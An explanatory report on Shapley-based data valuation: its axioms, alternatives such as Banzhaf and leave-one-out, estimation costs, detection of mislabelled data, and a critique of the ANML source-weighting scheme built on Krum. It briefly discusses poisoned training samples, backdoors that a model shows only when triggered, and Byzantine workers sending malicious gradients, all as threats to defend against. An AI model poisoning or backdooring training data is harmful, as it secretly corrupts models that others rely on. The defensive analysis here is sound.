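# Structural limits of Shapley-based data valuation: fixed utilities, time and poisoned data

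## How Shapley-based data valuation works

Data valuation assigns each training example or data source a number for its contribution to a machine-learning model. Shapley-based data valuation calculates this number with a method from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how players can divide what they produce together. Here the players are the pieces of data, and their joint product is the performance of the trained model. The Shapley value of a piece of data is the improvement in performance when it is added to the pieces before it, averaged over all possible orders of adding them.

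Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In the original paper, *A value for n-person games* (2009 online edition), he used a few axioms to derive a number for the prospect of having to play a game. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) later described it as the worth that a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition.

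Two groups applied the idea to training data in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the method Data Shapley. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) took up the idea in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* while building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients submit part of their medical records to the market, and analysts pay to train a model on them. The market required a rule for distributing this payment to the patients. In this report, contributors are people or organisations that supply data in this way and may receive credit or payment for it.

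### The utility function

Ghorbani and Zou start from a fixed set of training data, a learning algorithm and a performance metric. In their example, 1,000 patients each supply a medical history and a record of whether they had heart disease. The algorithm trains a small neural network on these records, and the metric is the network's accuracy on other patients. A player, the unit being valued, can be larger or smaller than one record. Ghorbani and Zou also valued 22 British health centres, each as one player, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that credit anything from single tokens (fragments of text) to whole domains of data.

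The algorithm and the metric together make up the utility function, which gives a score to every coalition, meaning every subset of the data. To score a coalition $S$, one trains a model on $S$ alone and measures how well it does, usually on a validation set of held-out examples. In symbols,

$$v(S) = M(\mathcal{A}(S)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm and $M$ the metric. The empty coalition serves as the baseline, and most authors set its score to zero.

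A data value is always relative to these scores. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a patient's record may be worth one amount for predicting whether someone will develop heart disease and another for predicting the age of onset. A record's value also depends on the rest of the data, and it falls when similar records join the training set, as Wang and Jia (2022) point out in *Data Banzhaf*. For the same reason, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) warn in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* that a value computed in a seller's data set may not hold in a buyer's. They propose averaging the value over many data sets drawn from the same distribution.

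### The formula

The change in score when player $i$ joins a given coalition is the player's marginal contribution to that coalition. For $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

For any order $\pi$ of the players, player $i$'s contribution is how much the score rises when $i$ joins the players ahead of it (the set $P_i^{\pi}$). The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this contribution over all $n!$ possible orders.

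Suppose that three contributors, A, B and C, supply data. A model trained on A's data alone scores 10, and one trained on B's alone scores 20. A and B together score 40. C's data scores 0 alone and never changes the score of any coalition it joins. There are six joining orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 20 | 0 |
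| B, C, A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 25 | 0 |

A and B have separate scores that add up to 30, but together they score 40. The extra 10 is credited to whichever is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 5 more than its score alone.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, since it makes no difference in what sequence the earlier players arrived. Grouping the repeats gives an equivalent formula over coalitions:

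$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. Each coalition size has a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. A's contribution therefore has weight 1/3 when A joins nobody, 1/6 when A joins only B, 1/6 when A joins only C, and 1/3 when A joins both. The weighted sum is again 15.

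### The four axioms

The usual case for this average over any other rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the score of the full data set, measured from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same value.
- Linearity: if a utility function is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those two.
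- Null player: a player who never changes the score of any coalition receives zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every possible utility function. In his own paper, Shapley proved this with three axioms, because one of them combined efficiency and the null player condition.

The example shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Its scores are the sum of three simpler games: the first gives 10 whenever A is present, the second gives 20 whenever B is present, and the third gives 10 only when A and B are both present. In the third game, C is a null player and gets nothing, while A and B are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 5 each. The same reasoning gives A the whole 10 in the first game and B the whole 20 in the second. Linearity then requires adding each player's amounts across the games, which gives A 15, B 25 and C 0. Any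 utility function can be broken down into games of this kind, so the same argument applies to all of them.

Jia (2020), in *What is my data worth?*, interprets the efficiency axiom as contributors' expectation that they will receive the whole benefit. Linearity lets an accountant value the data separately for each task and add up the results. All four axioms, though, take the scores as given. Following earlier game theory, Shapley assumed that utility is objective and that players can transfer it to one another.

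### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and other semivalues

The Shapley value is one way of weighting marginal contributions among many. Leave-one-out, the simplest alternative, counts only what the score would lose if the player dropped out of the full data set:

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the others. Both are semivalues, meaning weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) writes all three in one formula in which only the weights differ. The table below applies these weights to the example above and to a different case, in which the data of A, B and C scores 30 when all three are present and is useless otherwise.

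| Rule | Weight on each coalition of size $s$ | Example: A, B, C | All three needed: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $1/\left[n\binom{n-1}{s}\right]$ | 15, 25, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{n-1}$ | 15, 25, 0 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s=n-1$, otherwise 0 | 20, 30, 0 | 30, 30, 30 |

Banzhaf and Shapley agree in the original example because C contributes nothing, so the game effectively has two players. In the other case, the Banzhaf values add up to 22.5 of the 30 points available, while the leave-one-out values add up to 90. Leave-one-out values can also fall short of the total. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, describe three contributors, two of whom hold the same data. That data earns two thirds of the maximum score, and the other contributor's data adds the remaining third. Removing either duplicate leaves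 the score unchanged, so leave-one-out values both at zero. The Shapley value gives each contributor one third.

The Shapley value is unique only because of the efficiency axiom, which fixes what the values must add up to. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) restates an older theorem that the rules satisfying the other three axioms are exactly the semivalues, of which there are infinitely many. (This theorem uses a slightly stronger null player axiom, in which a player who adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition receives $c$.) Ghorbani and Zou's original proposition omits efficiency and concludes that the remaining conditions force the Shapley formula up to a constant. This conclusion is too strong, because leave-one-out also meets those conditions.

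Whether efficiency matters depends on the use. Kwon and Zou consider it inessential in machine learning because many applications need only a ranking, which stays the same if every value is doubled. Wang and Jia add that a model's score is often not directly related to money. Someone dividing a fixed payment has more reason to want values that add up to the total, although rescaling can also achieve this.

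Giving up efficiency allows the weights to be chosen for other purposes. Adding one example to a large training set barely changes the score, so large coalitions provide little information about that example's value. In tests with 200 training examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, Kwon and Zou could not distinguish the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled examples once coalitions grew past about 150. Their Beta Shapley values can therefore put more weight on small coalitions. Wang and Jia addressed randomness in training, which can give different scores to two models trained on the same data. They proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest disturbance to the scores before the ranking of two clearly distinguishable examples can flip. Across five training runs on CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86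 for Banzhaf values and 0.04 for Shapley values.

### Estimating the values

Calculating Shapley values exactly for an arbitrary utility function requires the score of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), a proposal for weighting training data by its source and age, gives the count as about a million for 20 examples and $10^{15}$ for 50. Each score normally requires training another model.

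Permutation sampling avoids most of this work by averaging over a random selection of joining orders. For each order, one adds the players in turn, retrains after each addition and records the change in score. A player's estimate is the average of its changes across the orders drawn so far. In the three-contributor example, drawing A, B, C and C, A, B would give A an estimate of 10, while drawing A, B, C and B, C, A would give 15, the true value. With enough draws, the average approaches the Shapley value. The changes within any one order add up to the full score, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after a single order.

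Ghorbani and Zou add a shortcut called truncated Monte Carlo. Once the players already added bring the score within a chosen tolerance of the full-data score, the algorithm stops retraining and records a contribution of zero for each player left in that order. They used it to value data in several tasks, including detecting mislabelled examples.

Sampling remains expensive for anyone who wants a guarantee. Jia and colleagues give a number of random orders that is enough to keep the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

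$$\frac{2r^2 n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $r$ is the range of the utility function and the error is the square root of the summed squared errors of all the values. For 1,000 contributors, a score between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2.1 million orders, each with up to 1,000 rounds of training. An algorithm that can update its model as data arrives needs only one pass through the data per order.

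Jia and colleagues reduced the growth in the number of scores needed from roughly $n^2\log n$ to $n(\log n)^2$. Their method scores random coalitions and uses each score to estimate the differences between many contributors' values at once. Some kinds of model allow much larger reductions. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case from the most similar training examples, so most coalitions need no separate calculation. Jia reports computing exact values for 1.5 million images in a few seconds per test image. For models trained step by step, Wang, Mittal, Song and Jia proposed valuing data within a single training run in 2025, a method that *Local Shapley* (2026) cites among earlier work.

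### Three alleged limits

Zahn and colleagues allege three limits of Shapley-based methods that faster estimation would not fix. First, the methods assume one fixed utility function, such as accuracy, although the value of a scientific contribution differs from one domain to another. Second, they do not account for time, so a 50-year-old foundational result and yesterday's incremental experiment receive equal credit if their marginal contributions are equal. Third, they do not account for the quality of the source, so a poisoned sample (a training example supplied or altered to damage or secretly change the model) earns positive credit if it happens to reduce the model's error in training.

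## The case for crediting data by its marginal contribution

Defenders of Shapley-based valuation can give the same answer to all three objections. The method divides the credit for a result, and its users decide which result counts. Once they agree on a utility function, only one division of the credit satisfies the four axioms. Anyone who wants a different division, whether to reward foundational work or to penalise an unreliable source, must change the utility function or give up an axiom.

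### The fairness argument

Each axiom prevents a complaint that a contributor could otherwise make. In the hospital's data market, for example, symmetry requires equal payment for two patients whose records improve every coalition by the same amount, so neither can object that the other received more. The null player axiom pays nothing to a patient whose records never change any score, so the patients whose records helped can't object to sharing the payment with someone who contributed nothing.

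Efficiency settles disputes about the total by requiring the values to add up to the model's score. If they added up to less, the patients could ask who kept the rest, and if they added up to more, the analysts would be paying for accuracy they never received. Leave-one-out values can add up to too little or too much, as the earlier examples showed.

Linearity is less obviously a requirement of fairness. Ghorbani and Zou justify it by noting that a model's performance is usually a sum over individual test cases. Without linearity, a patient could be paid less just because the records were valued for all the test cases together instead of one at a time.

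The formula also guarantees that if one example's marginal contribution is at least as large as another's in every coalition, it receives at least as much credit. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this property desirability.

This argument covers only the gain from one model. Ghorbani and Zou called their properties a reasonable starting point and accepted that some settings may need different ones. Their framework leaves out privacy and people's personal connection to their data. They did not propose paying people exactly according to the values of their data, although later royalty schemes do tie payment to such values.

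### Choosing the utility function

The utility function is fixed during one calculation, but users can change it and calculate again. Ghorbani and Zou did this with 1,155 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, which they collected through Google image search and expected to include many mislabelled or irrelevant ones. They valued each image by how much it helped a model classify 400 expert-labelled images taken with a dermatoscope, a skin microscope. After they deleted the images with negative values and gave the more valuable ones more weight in training, accuracy on another 400 such expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

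They used the same procedure on a model that classifies faces by gender. Only 21% of the training images showed women and 5% showed Black people. Their metric was accuracy on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour. Every training image with a negative value showed a man, while the most valuable fifth showed women. Accuracy on separate images from the balanced set rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. Because they chose this metric, credit went to people who were under-represented in the training data.

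A utility function can also give honest data a negative value. When Ghorbani and Zou valued data from British health centres for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the whole population, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that the centre's patients were unusual, which would not make its records inaccurate. The value measures how well data serves the chosen purpose, and contributors may disagree about what that purpose should be. It also depends on the validation set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) points out that Shapley methods usually assume this set is fixed and free of errors.

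### Finding mislabelled data

If the values track quality, mislabelled examples should have low values. Ghorbani and Zou tested this in 2019 by adding errors to three training sets. They mislabelled 600 of 3,000 examples in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. The models were a naive Bayes classifier for the spam, logistic regression for the flowers and a small neural network for the clothing. They calculated the values on 1,000 separate examples, then inspected the training data from the lowest value upwards.

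In all three datasets, the planted errors had some of the lowest values, and inspecting the lowest-valued points first found them sooner than leave-one-out or a random order did. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well on the flower data but performed about the same as random inspection on the spam and clothing data.

The values also predicted the effect of removing or adding data. Ghorbani and Zou trained one model for breast cancer and one for skin cancer, each on 500 patients who developed the disease and 500 who did not. Removing the highest-valued patients made predictions worse, while removing the lowest-valued ones improved them. They also trained a model to estimate a new patient's value from the patient's record. Adding the patients with the highest estimates improved accuracy faster than adding patients at random. They measured all these effects on patients they had not used to calculate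 the values.

In a later, larger comparison, *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven valuation methods after flipping between 5% and 20% of the labels. Data Shapley found the errors better than random guessing, but Data-OOB, which compares an example's label with the predictions of models trained without that example, usually did much better. With 20% of labels flipped in a particle-physics dataset, Data-OOB had an F1 score of 0.65, against 0.53 for a nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value and 0.29 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of planted errors that a method finds with the share of its flagged examples that are errors. A perfect detector scores 1.) No method was best at every task, and *LossVal* (2024) reports the same from a later comparison.

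A more recent benchmark appears in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026). The researchers flipped 5% of the training labels in 12 datasets and flagged the examples with the lowest values. The table gives F1 scores for five of the methods. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing an example.

| Method | Average F1 over 12 datasets | Range |
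|---|---|---|
| Shapley, soft-label utility | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.48 |
| Shapley, hard-label utility | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Random values | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |

The soft-label Shapley values beat leave-one-out on 11 of 12 datasets and tied with it on the other, where both did worse than random values. They are still a rough guide. Even on their best dataset, where they found 77% of the planted errors, about six in ten of the examples they flagged had correct labels.

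The two Shapley rows apply the same rule to different utility functions. Both use a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the neighbours vote on the label. The soft-label utility is the share of neighbours with the correct label, while the hard-label utility depends only on whether the vote gives the correct label. One wrong label among many correct ones lowers the share but rarely changes the result of the vote.

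Soft-label values therefore find more errors, but many of those errors do little harm. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, changing the labels of the first few examples flagged by soft-label values often left accuracy unchanged, while changing the labels with the lowest hard-label values improved it significantly, even though many of those were not planted errors. As defenders of the method would expect, someone cleaning a dataset can choose the utility function that suits their goal.

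These experiments all plant errors that tend to lower the measured score. They are less reassuring about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, because a backdoor may not lower that score.

### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues proved that a buyer can go badly wrong by assuming that the dataset whose examples have the larger total Shapley value will train the better model. They considered any procedure, deterministic or randomized, that decides from the Shapley values alone whether dataset $S_2$ has higher utility than dataset $S_1$.

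They measured its reliability in the worst case. Let TruePos be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all utility functions for which $S_2$ is better. Let TrueNeg be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all those for which $S_1$ is at least as good. Then, for every procedure,

$$\text{TruePos} + \text{TrueNeg} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 1, because it is right half the time in each situation. Without assumptions about the utility function, no method that uses the Shapley values can guarantee more.

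Very different utility functions can produce the same Shapley values. With 20 examples, the Shapley formula reduces about a million coalition scores to 20 numbers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with three contributors and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the separate-data case, each contributor holds data from a different source. In the shared-data case, contributors 1 and 2 hold data from the same two sources, and contributor 3 holds data from the third.

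| Coalition | Score, separate data | Score, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each contributor | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A buyer who can afford only two contributors can choose any pair if the data is separate, but must include contributor 3 if the data is shared. The Shapley values are identical in both cases, so the buyer cannot use them to tell which case applies.

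The two columns differ only for coalitions that contain exactly one of contributors 1 and 2, where the shared-data score is 1/3 higher. In any joining order, the first of these two to join therefore adds 1/3 more to the score, and the second adds 1/3 less. Each joins first in half of the orders, so the differences cancel in the average.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. If we add an amount $a$ to the score of every coalition that contains exactly one member of a chosen group of two or more players, the first member to join gains $a$, the second loses $a$, and no other contribution changes. All the Shapley values stay the same. A suitable group and a large enough $a$, positive or negative, can reverse the ranking of any two different datasets, as long as neither is empty or contains all the data.

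Some of these altered utility functions would be too erratic to come from a real learning algorithm, so the theorem does not imply that Shapley values usually fail in practice. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values, so switching to either one does not avoid the problem.

The theorem is a stronger objection to using Shapley values for buying data than to using them for dividing credit. In the shared-data case, contributors 1 and 2 supply the same data and split the credit for it, so giving each of the three contributors a third is defensible. But a buyer can't use those equal shares to decide which contributors to choose.

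### When the scores select well

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which choosing the highest-valued examples is optimal. Suppose that the data consists of $k$ clean examples and some bad ones, and that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility. In symbols, for every bad example $i$, every clean example $j$ and every coalition $S$ containing neither,

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) \le v(S\cup\{j\}).$$

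Each clean example then has a Shapley value at least as high as each bad one, by the desirability property. The clean examples also form the best set of size $k$, because swapping the bad examples in any other set of that size for the missing clean ones, one at a time, never lowers the score. Apart from ties, the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values therefore form the best set.

Mixed-quality data comes close to meeting this condition. A wrong label usually teaches the model something false, so a correctly labelled example is rarely a worse choice. This helps explain why Shapley values do well at finding planted errors. But the guarantee applies only when the buyer wants exactly as many examples as there are clean ones, so it does not help in choosing the best 100 out of 1,000 clean examples.

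The experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues flipped different shares of the labels in several datasets, used Shapley values to select training sets of various sizes, and compared these with 50,000 random sets of each size. On the original data, the Shapley selections were sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than the average random set, and far below the best one. When many labels were flipped, the Shapley selections matched or beat the best random set.

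A stronger guarantee covers selections of every size. It holds if each example has a fixed weight and the utility depends only on the total weight of the chosen examples and never falls as that total rises. For some learning algorithms, the utility has this property when it is defined as whether the model gets one validation example right. Accuracy over a whole validation set generally does not have it, because a training example can help with some validation examples and hurt with others.

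### NASH

Tian and colleagues build on this difference in a selection method called NASH. They keep the Shapley formula but replace overall accuracy with a separate utility function for each validation example, equal to 1 if the model gets that example right and 0 otherwise. Each training example then has one Shapley value per validation example.

Their theory assumes that, for each validation example, a training example either never turns a right prediction into a wrong one or never turns a wrong prediction into a right one. They checked this on a dataset of wind measurements by sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of training and validation examples. Even for the training example that broke this rule most often, only 0.16% of the contributions did so. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of a training set's values for one validation example can indicate, with high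 probability, whether the model will get that example right. A sum above a certain threshold indicates that it will.

Averaging these sums over the validation set would achieve nothing, because linearity turns them back into the ordinary Shapley values for accuracy. NASH instead gives diminishing returns to each sum. For a candidate training set $M$, let $\hat{u}_z(M)$ be the sum of its members' values for validation example $z$. NASH looks for the set of the required size that maximises

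$$\sum_z \left[1-e^{-\lambda \hat{u}_z(M)}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the returns diminish. It builds the set step by step, each time adding the training example that raises this total most. An example that helps with a neglected part of the validation set therefore counts for more than one that helps where the model already does well.

In the shared-data case, with each of the three sources as one validation example, contributors 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for each of the first two sources, while contributor 3 has a value of 1 for the third. With $\lambda=1$, the pair of contributors 1 and 2 scores about 1.26 and a pair that includes contributor 3 scores about 1.42, so NASH correctly ranks the pair with contributor 3 higher. In the separate-data case, it correctly gives all pairs the same score, 1.26.

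Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small tabular datasets and on fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B, two language models that are small by 2026 standards. On data without planted errors, ordinary Shapley selection was sometimes no better than random, while NASH beat it and the other methods at every selection size in the main experiments. Adding label noise made ordinary Shapley selection more effective, but NASH still beat it. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf values. It adds little computation because the separate utilities come from the same trained models as overall accuracy. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took about 53 seconds once the values were available.

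NASH thus supports the defenders' claim that a poor result can come from the utility function and the way people use the values, rather than from the Shapley formula. But it does not supply a new price for each contributor, because the benefit of adding someone's data depends on what the buyer has already selected. Two contributors with identical data can be worth very different amounts, depending on which one the buyer considers first.

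## The case for weighting data by source, verification and age

Shapley-based methods value data only by its effect on a model's score. People who buy training data often also know who supplied it, whether anyone has checked it and how old it is. Zahn and colleagues want these facts to affect how much credit the data receives, and their three criticisms of Shapley-based valuation follow from this aim.

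### The three charges

AI developers increasingly train on expert data, such as clinical records, research data and collections curated by specialists, but ordinary training gives a Nobel laureate's work the same weight as an unverified submission. Pay for expert labour already varies by field. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026 and some other specialists less than half as much. However, an hourly rate pays for an expert's time, regardless of how the work affects the model.

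Zahn and colleagues want credit to follow knowledge across fields and over time. In their example, a theorem in combinatorial chemistry leads to a drug target twenty years later, which then helps to train a predictive model. They also object that a valuation that ignores the source gives experts no more credit than unverified contributors. They raise their three objections, about the fixed utility function, time and source quality, in a short passage with no proof or experiment. The rest of the paper presents an alternative.

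### The four factors

Their method, Attribution-Native Machine Learning (ANML), gives training example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = q_i \times v_i \times r_i \times T_i.$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. The quality factor $q$ measures whether the example pulls the model in a similar direction to other examples. The verification factor $v$ reflects whether anyone has checked the data, $r$ is the contributor's reputation, and $T$ falls as the data ages. Zahn and colleagues suggest these values for $v$ and $r$, without giving data to support them:

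| Factor | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Independently reproduced | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Verification | Peer-reviewed | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Verification | Contributor's institution confirmed | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Verification | Contributor's word only | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Verification | Flagged or retracted | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Reputation | Top contributor in the field | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Reputation | Established, with a good record | 0.70 to 0.90 |
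| Reputation | New contributor | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Reputation | History of poor data | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The age factor is $T_i = e^{-\delta \Delta t_i}$, where $\Delta t_i$ is the age of the data in years and $\delta$ is a decay rate for the field. The suggested rate is 0.001 for mathematics, 0.01 for established science, 0.1 for fast-moving machine-learning research and at least 0.5 for news. A 50-year-old result would keep 95% of its weight in mathematics, 61% in established science and less than 1% in machine learning. Age can only lower a weight, so a foundational result never gets more weight than a new one that is otherwise equal.

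A developer can use the weights to decide how often each example appears in training, or keep only the highest-weighted examples. Zahn and colleagues keep the top 70% in their experiments.

### Gradient consistency and Krum

The quality factor comes from Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues designed for training a model across many computers (*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017). Each computer, or worker, uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. A server normally averages the gradients and updates the model. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single faulty or malicious worker can force any update when the server averages gradients.

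Krum replaces the average with one of the submitted gradients. With $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are bad, it scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and it selects the gradient with the lowest score. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$.

Suppose that each gradient is a single number. Four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and an attacker sends −6. The average is −0.32, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest score. The honest gradients score 0.13, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.41, and the attacker's scores about 95, so Krum selects 1.0.

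ANML treats every training example as a separate worker. If $s_i$ is the Krum-style score of example $i$, then

$$q_i = 1 - \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

In the example above, the attacker gets a $q$ of 0 and every honest worker gets more than 0.99, which shows that one extreme outlier can hide almost all the differences among the other examples.

Zahn and colleagues describe ANML as identical to Krum when the other three factors equal 1. But Krum chooses one gradient, while ANML keeps 70% of the examples, which is closer to MultiKrum's averaging of several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. When 30% of the inputs are bad and MultiKrum averages the best 70%, they bound its squared error at about 7.8 times the variance of the honest inputs, compared with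 10.2 for Krum. The proof does not directly apply to ANML because it covers averaging gradients, whereas ANML fits an initial model to estimate $q$ and then trains its final model on the selected examples.

Gradient consistency can also undervalue expert data, which is often unusual. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested Krum without this assumption. They divided handwritten digits unevenly among 20 honest workers and made some digits much rarer than others. Averaging the gradients gave 98.8% accuracy, while Krum gave 89.9% because it favoured the most common digits over rarer ones. A specialist in a rare disease could get a low $q$ for the same reason.

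### Combining the factors

Multiplying the scores lets one low score override the others. This is useful when a low score indicates bad data. A source with $v=0.1$ and $r=0.15$ has a combined score of 0.015, about 43 times lower than a source with 0.8 for both. But if the scores are unreliable, one mistakenly low score can push good data out of the training set. Zahn and colleagues found that multiplying $q$ by random trust scores raised the error by up to 85% compared with using $q$ alone.

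They recommend a softmax blend instead. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total. The blend averages the shares from $q$ with those from the external score $v \times r$:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}(v \times r).$$

They then multiply the result by $T$. Suppose one example has a $q$ of 0.9 and an external score of 0.1, and another has 0.5 for both. Multiplying the two signals would put the second example far ahead, by 0.25 to 0.09. The blend puts the first slightly ahead if the exponentials of the two signals have equal totals.

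The choice matters more for payment than for training, because selection depends only on the ranking of the weights, while payment depends on their size. All the scores lie between 0 and 1, so before the age adjustment no example can have more than about 2.7 times the blended weight of another. An expert paid by these weights would earn at most 2.7 times as much per example as the least trusted contributor whose data the developer kept.

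The other alternative is a two-stage gate that determines whether to use the external scores. If every example has an external score above 0.35, the gate treats the data as clean and weights it equally. If not, it calculates the correlation between $q$ and the external scores. It uses the blend if the correlation is above 0.3 and $q$ alone otherwise.

Zahn and colleagues compared the three methods on Wine, a small standard dataset, after corrupting 30% of the labels. They varied how closely the external scores tracked the true quality of the data. The table shows how much each method reduced the error compared with $q$ alone.

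| Correlation with true quality | Multiplication | Softmax blend | Two-stage gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −79% | −5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | −31% | +8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | +6% | +25% | +14% |
| 0.7 | +40% | +45% | +35% |
| 1 | +80% | +80% | +80% |

They conclude that trust signals help only if their correlation with true quality is above about 0.5. This threshold applies to multiplication. The blend helped at a correlation of 0.3, and even with random signals it did only slightly worse than $q$ alone.

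### The Wine experiment

The main experiment used multiplication and was run on the Wine dataset, which has 178 samples in three classes, with 13 measurements per sample. Zahn and colleagues gave 30% of the training samples wrong labels, kept the 70% with the highest weights and trained a small neural network on them. They repeated this 100 times.

| Weighting | Test error |
|---|---|
| Uniform (all data) | 26.0% |
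| $q$ alone | 12.4% |
| $q \times v$ | 7.6% |
| $q \times v \times r$ | 4.6% |

Adding the age factor raised the error slightly, to 5.5%, in a dataset without meaningful dates. Keeping 70% of the samples matches the share of correct labels, which favors any method that ranks those labels highly. But the result does not depend on an exact match, because $q \times v \times r$ also had less than half the error of $q$ alone when Zahn and colleagues kept 50% or 90% of the samples.

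The credentials are a more serious concern, because Zahn and colleagues simulated them. They knew which labels they had corrupted, and they gave 70% of the good contributors a verification score between 0.70 and 0.85 and most of the bad ones low scores. Averaged over Wine and a breast-cancer dataset, $v \times r$ reduced the error by 51% compared with $q$ alone, and adding $q$ increased the reduction to only 56%. Most of the improvement therefore came from information they had put into the credentials.

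The blend gave mixed results on larger datasets, again with 30% wrong labels. On 1,797 images of digits, its error was 7.8%, against 28.3% for $q$ alone and 27.3% for uniform weights. On Adult Census, the largest dataset with 32,561 records, its error was 17.3%, against 17.7% for $q$ alone and 18.9% for uniform weights. Gradient consistency did poorly on Covertype, a dataset of 20,000 samples, where the error was 34.1% for $q$ alone, 29.3% for uniform weights and 28.8% for the blend. Zahn and colleagues think $q$ rejected legitimate but difficult examples near the boundaries between classes.

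Another test supports judging contributors as well as individual examples. Zahn and colleagues simulated ten contributors of digit images, four of them malicious. When the wrong labels were obvious, judging examples one by one improved the results by 58%, and judging whole contributors improved them by 74%. When the wrong labels were easy to confuse with the right ones, the improvements were 17% and 88%. Many suspicious examples from the same source are stronger evidence of malice than a single example, which may look like an honest mistake.

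The evidence for rewarding expertise among honest contributors is weaker. In a further simulation, ANML kept all the experts' data, 78% of the novices' and none of the attackers'. The error was 8.6%, compared with 15.5% using $q$ alone. However, the set-up specifies different credentials for experts and novices but no difference in the accuracy of their data, so removing the attackers' data could explain the whole improvement.

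### Faked credentials

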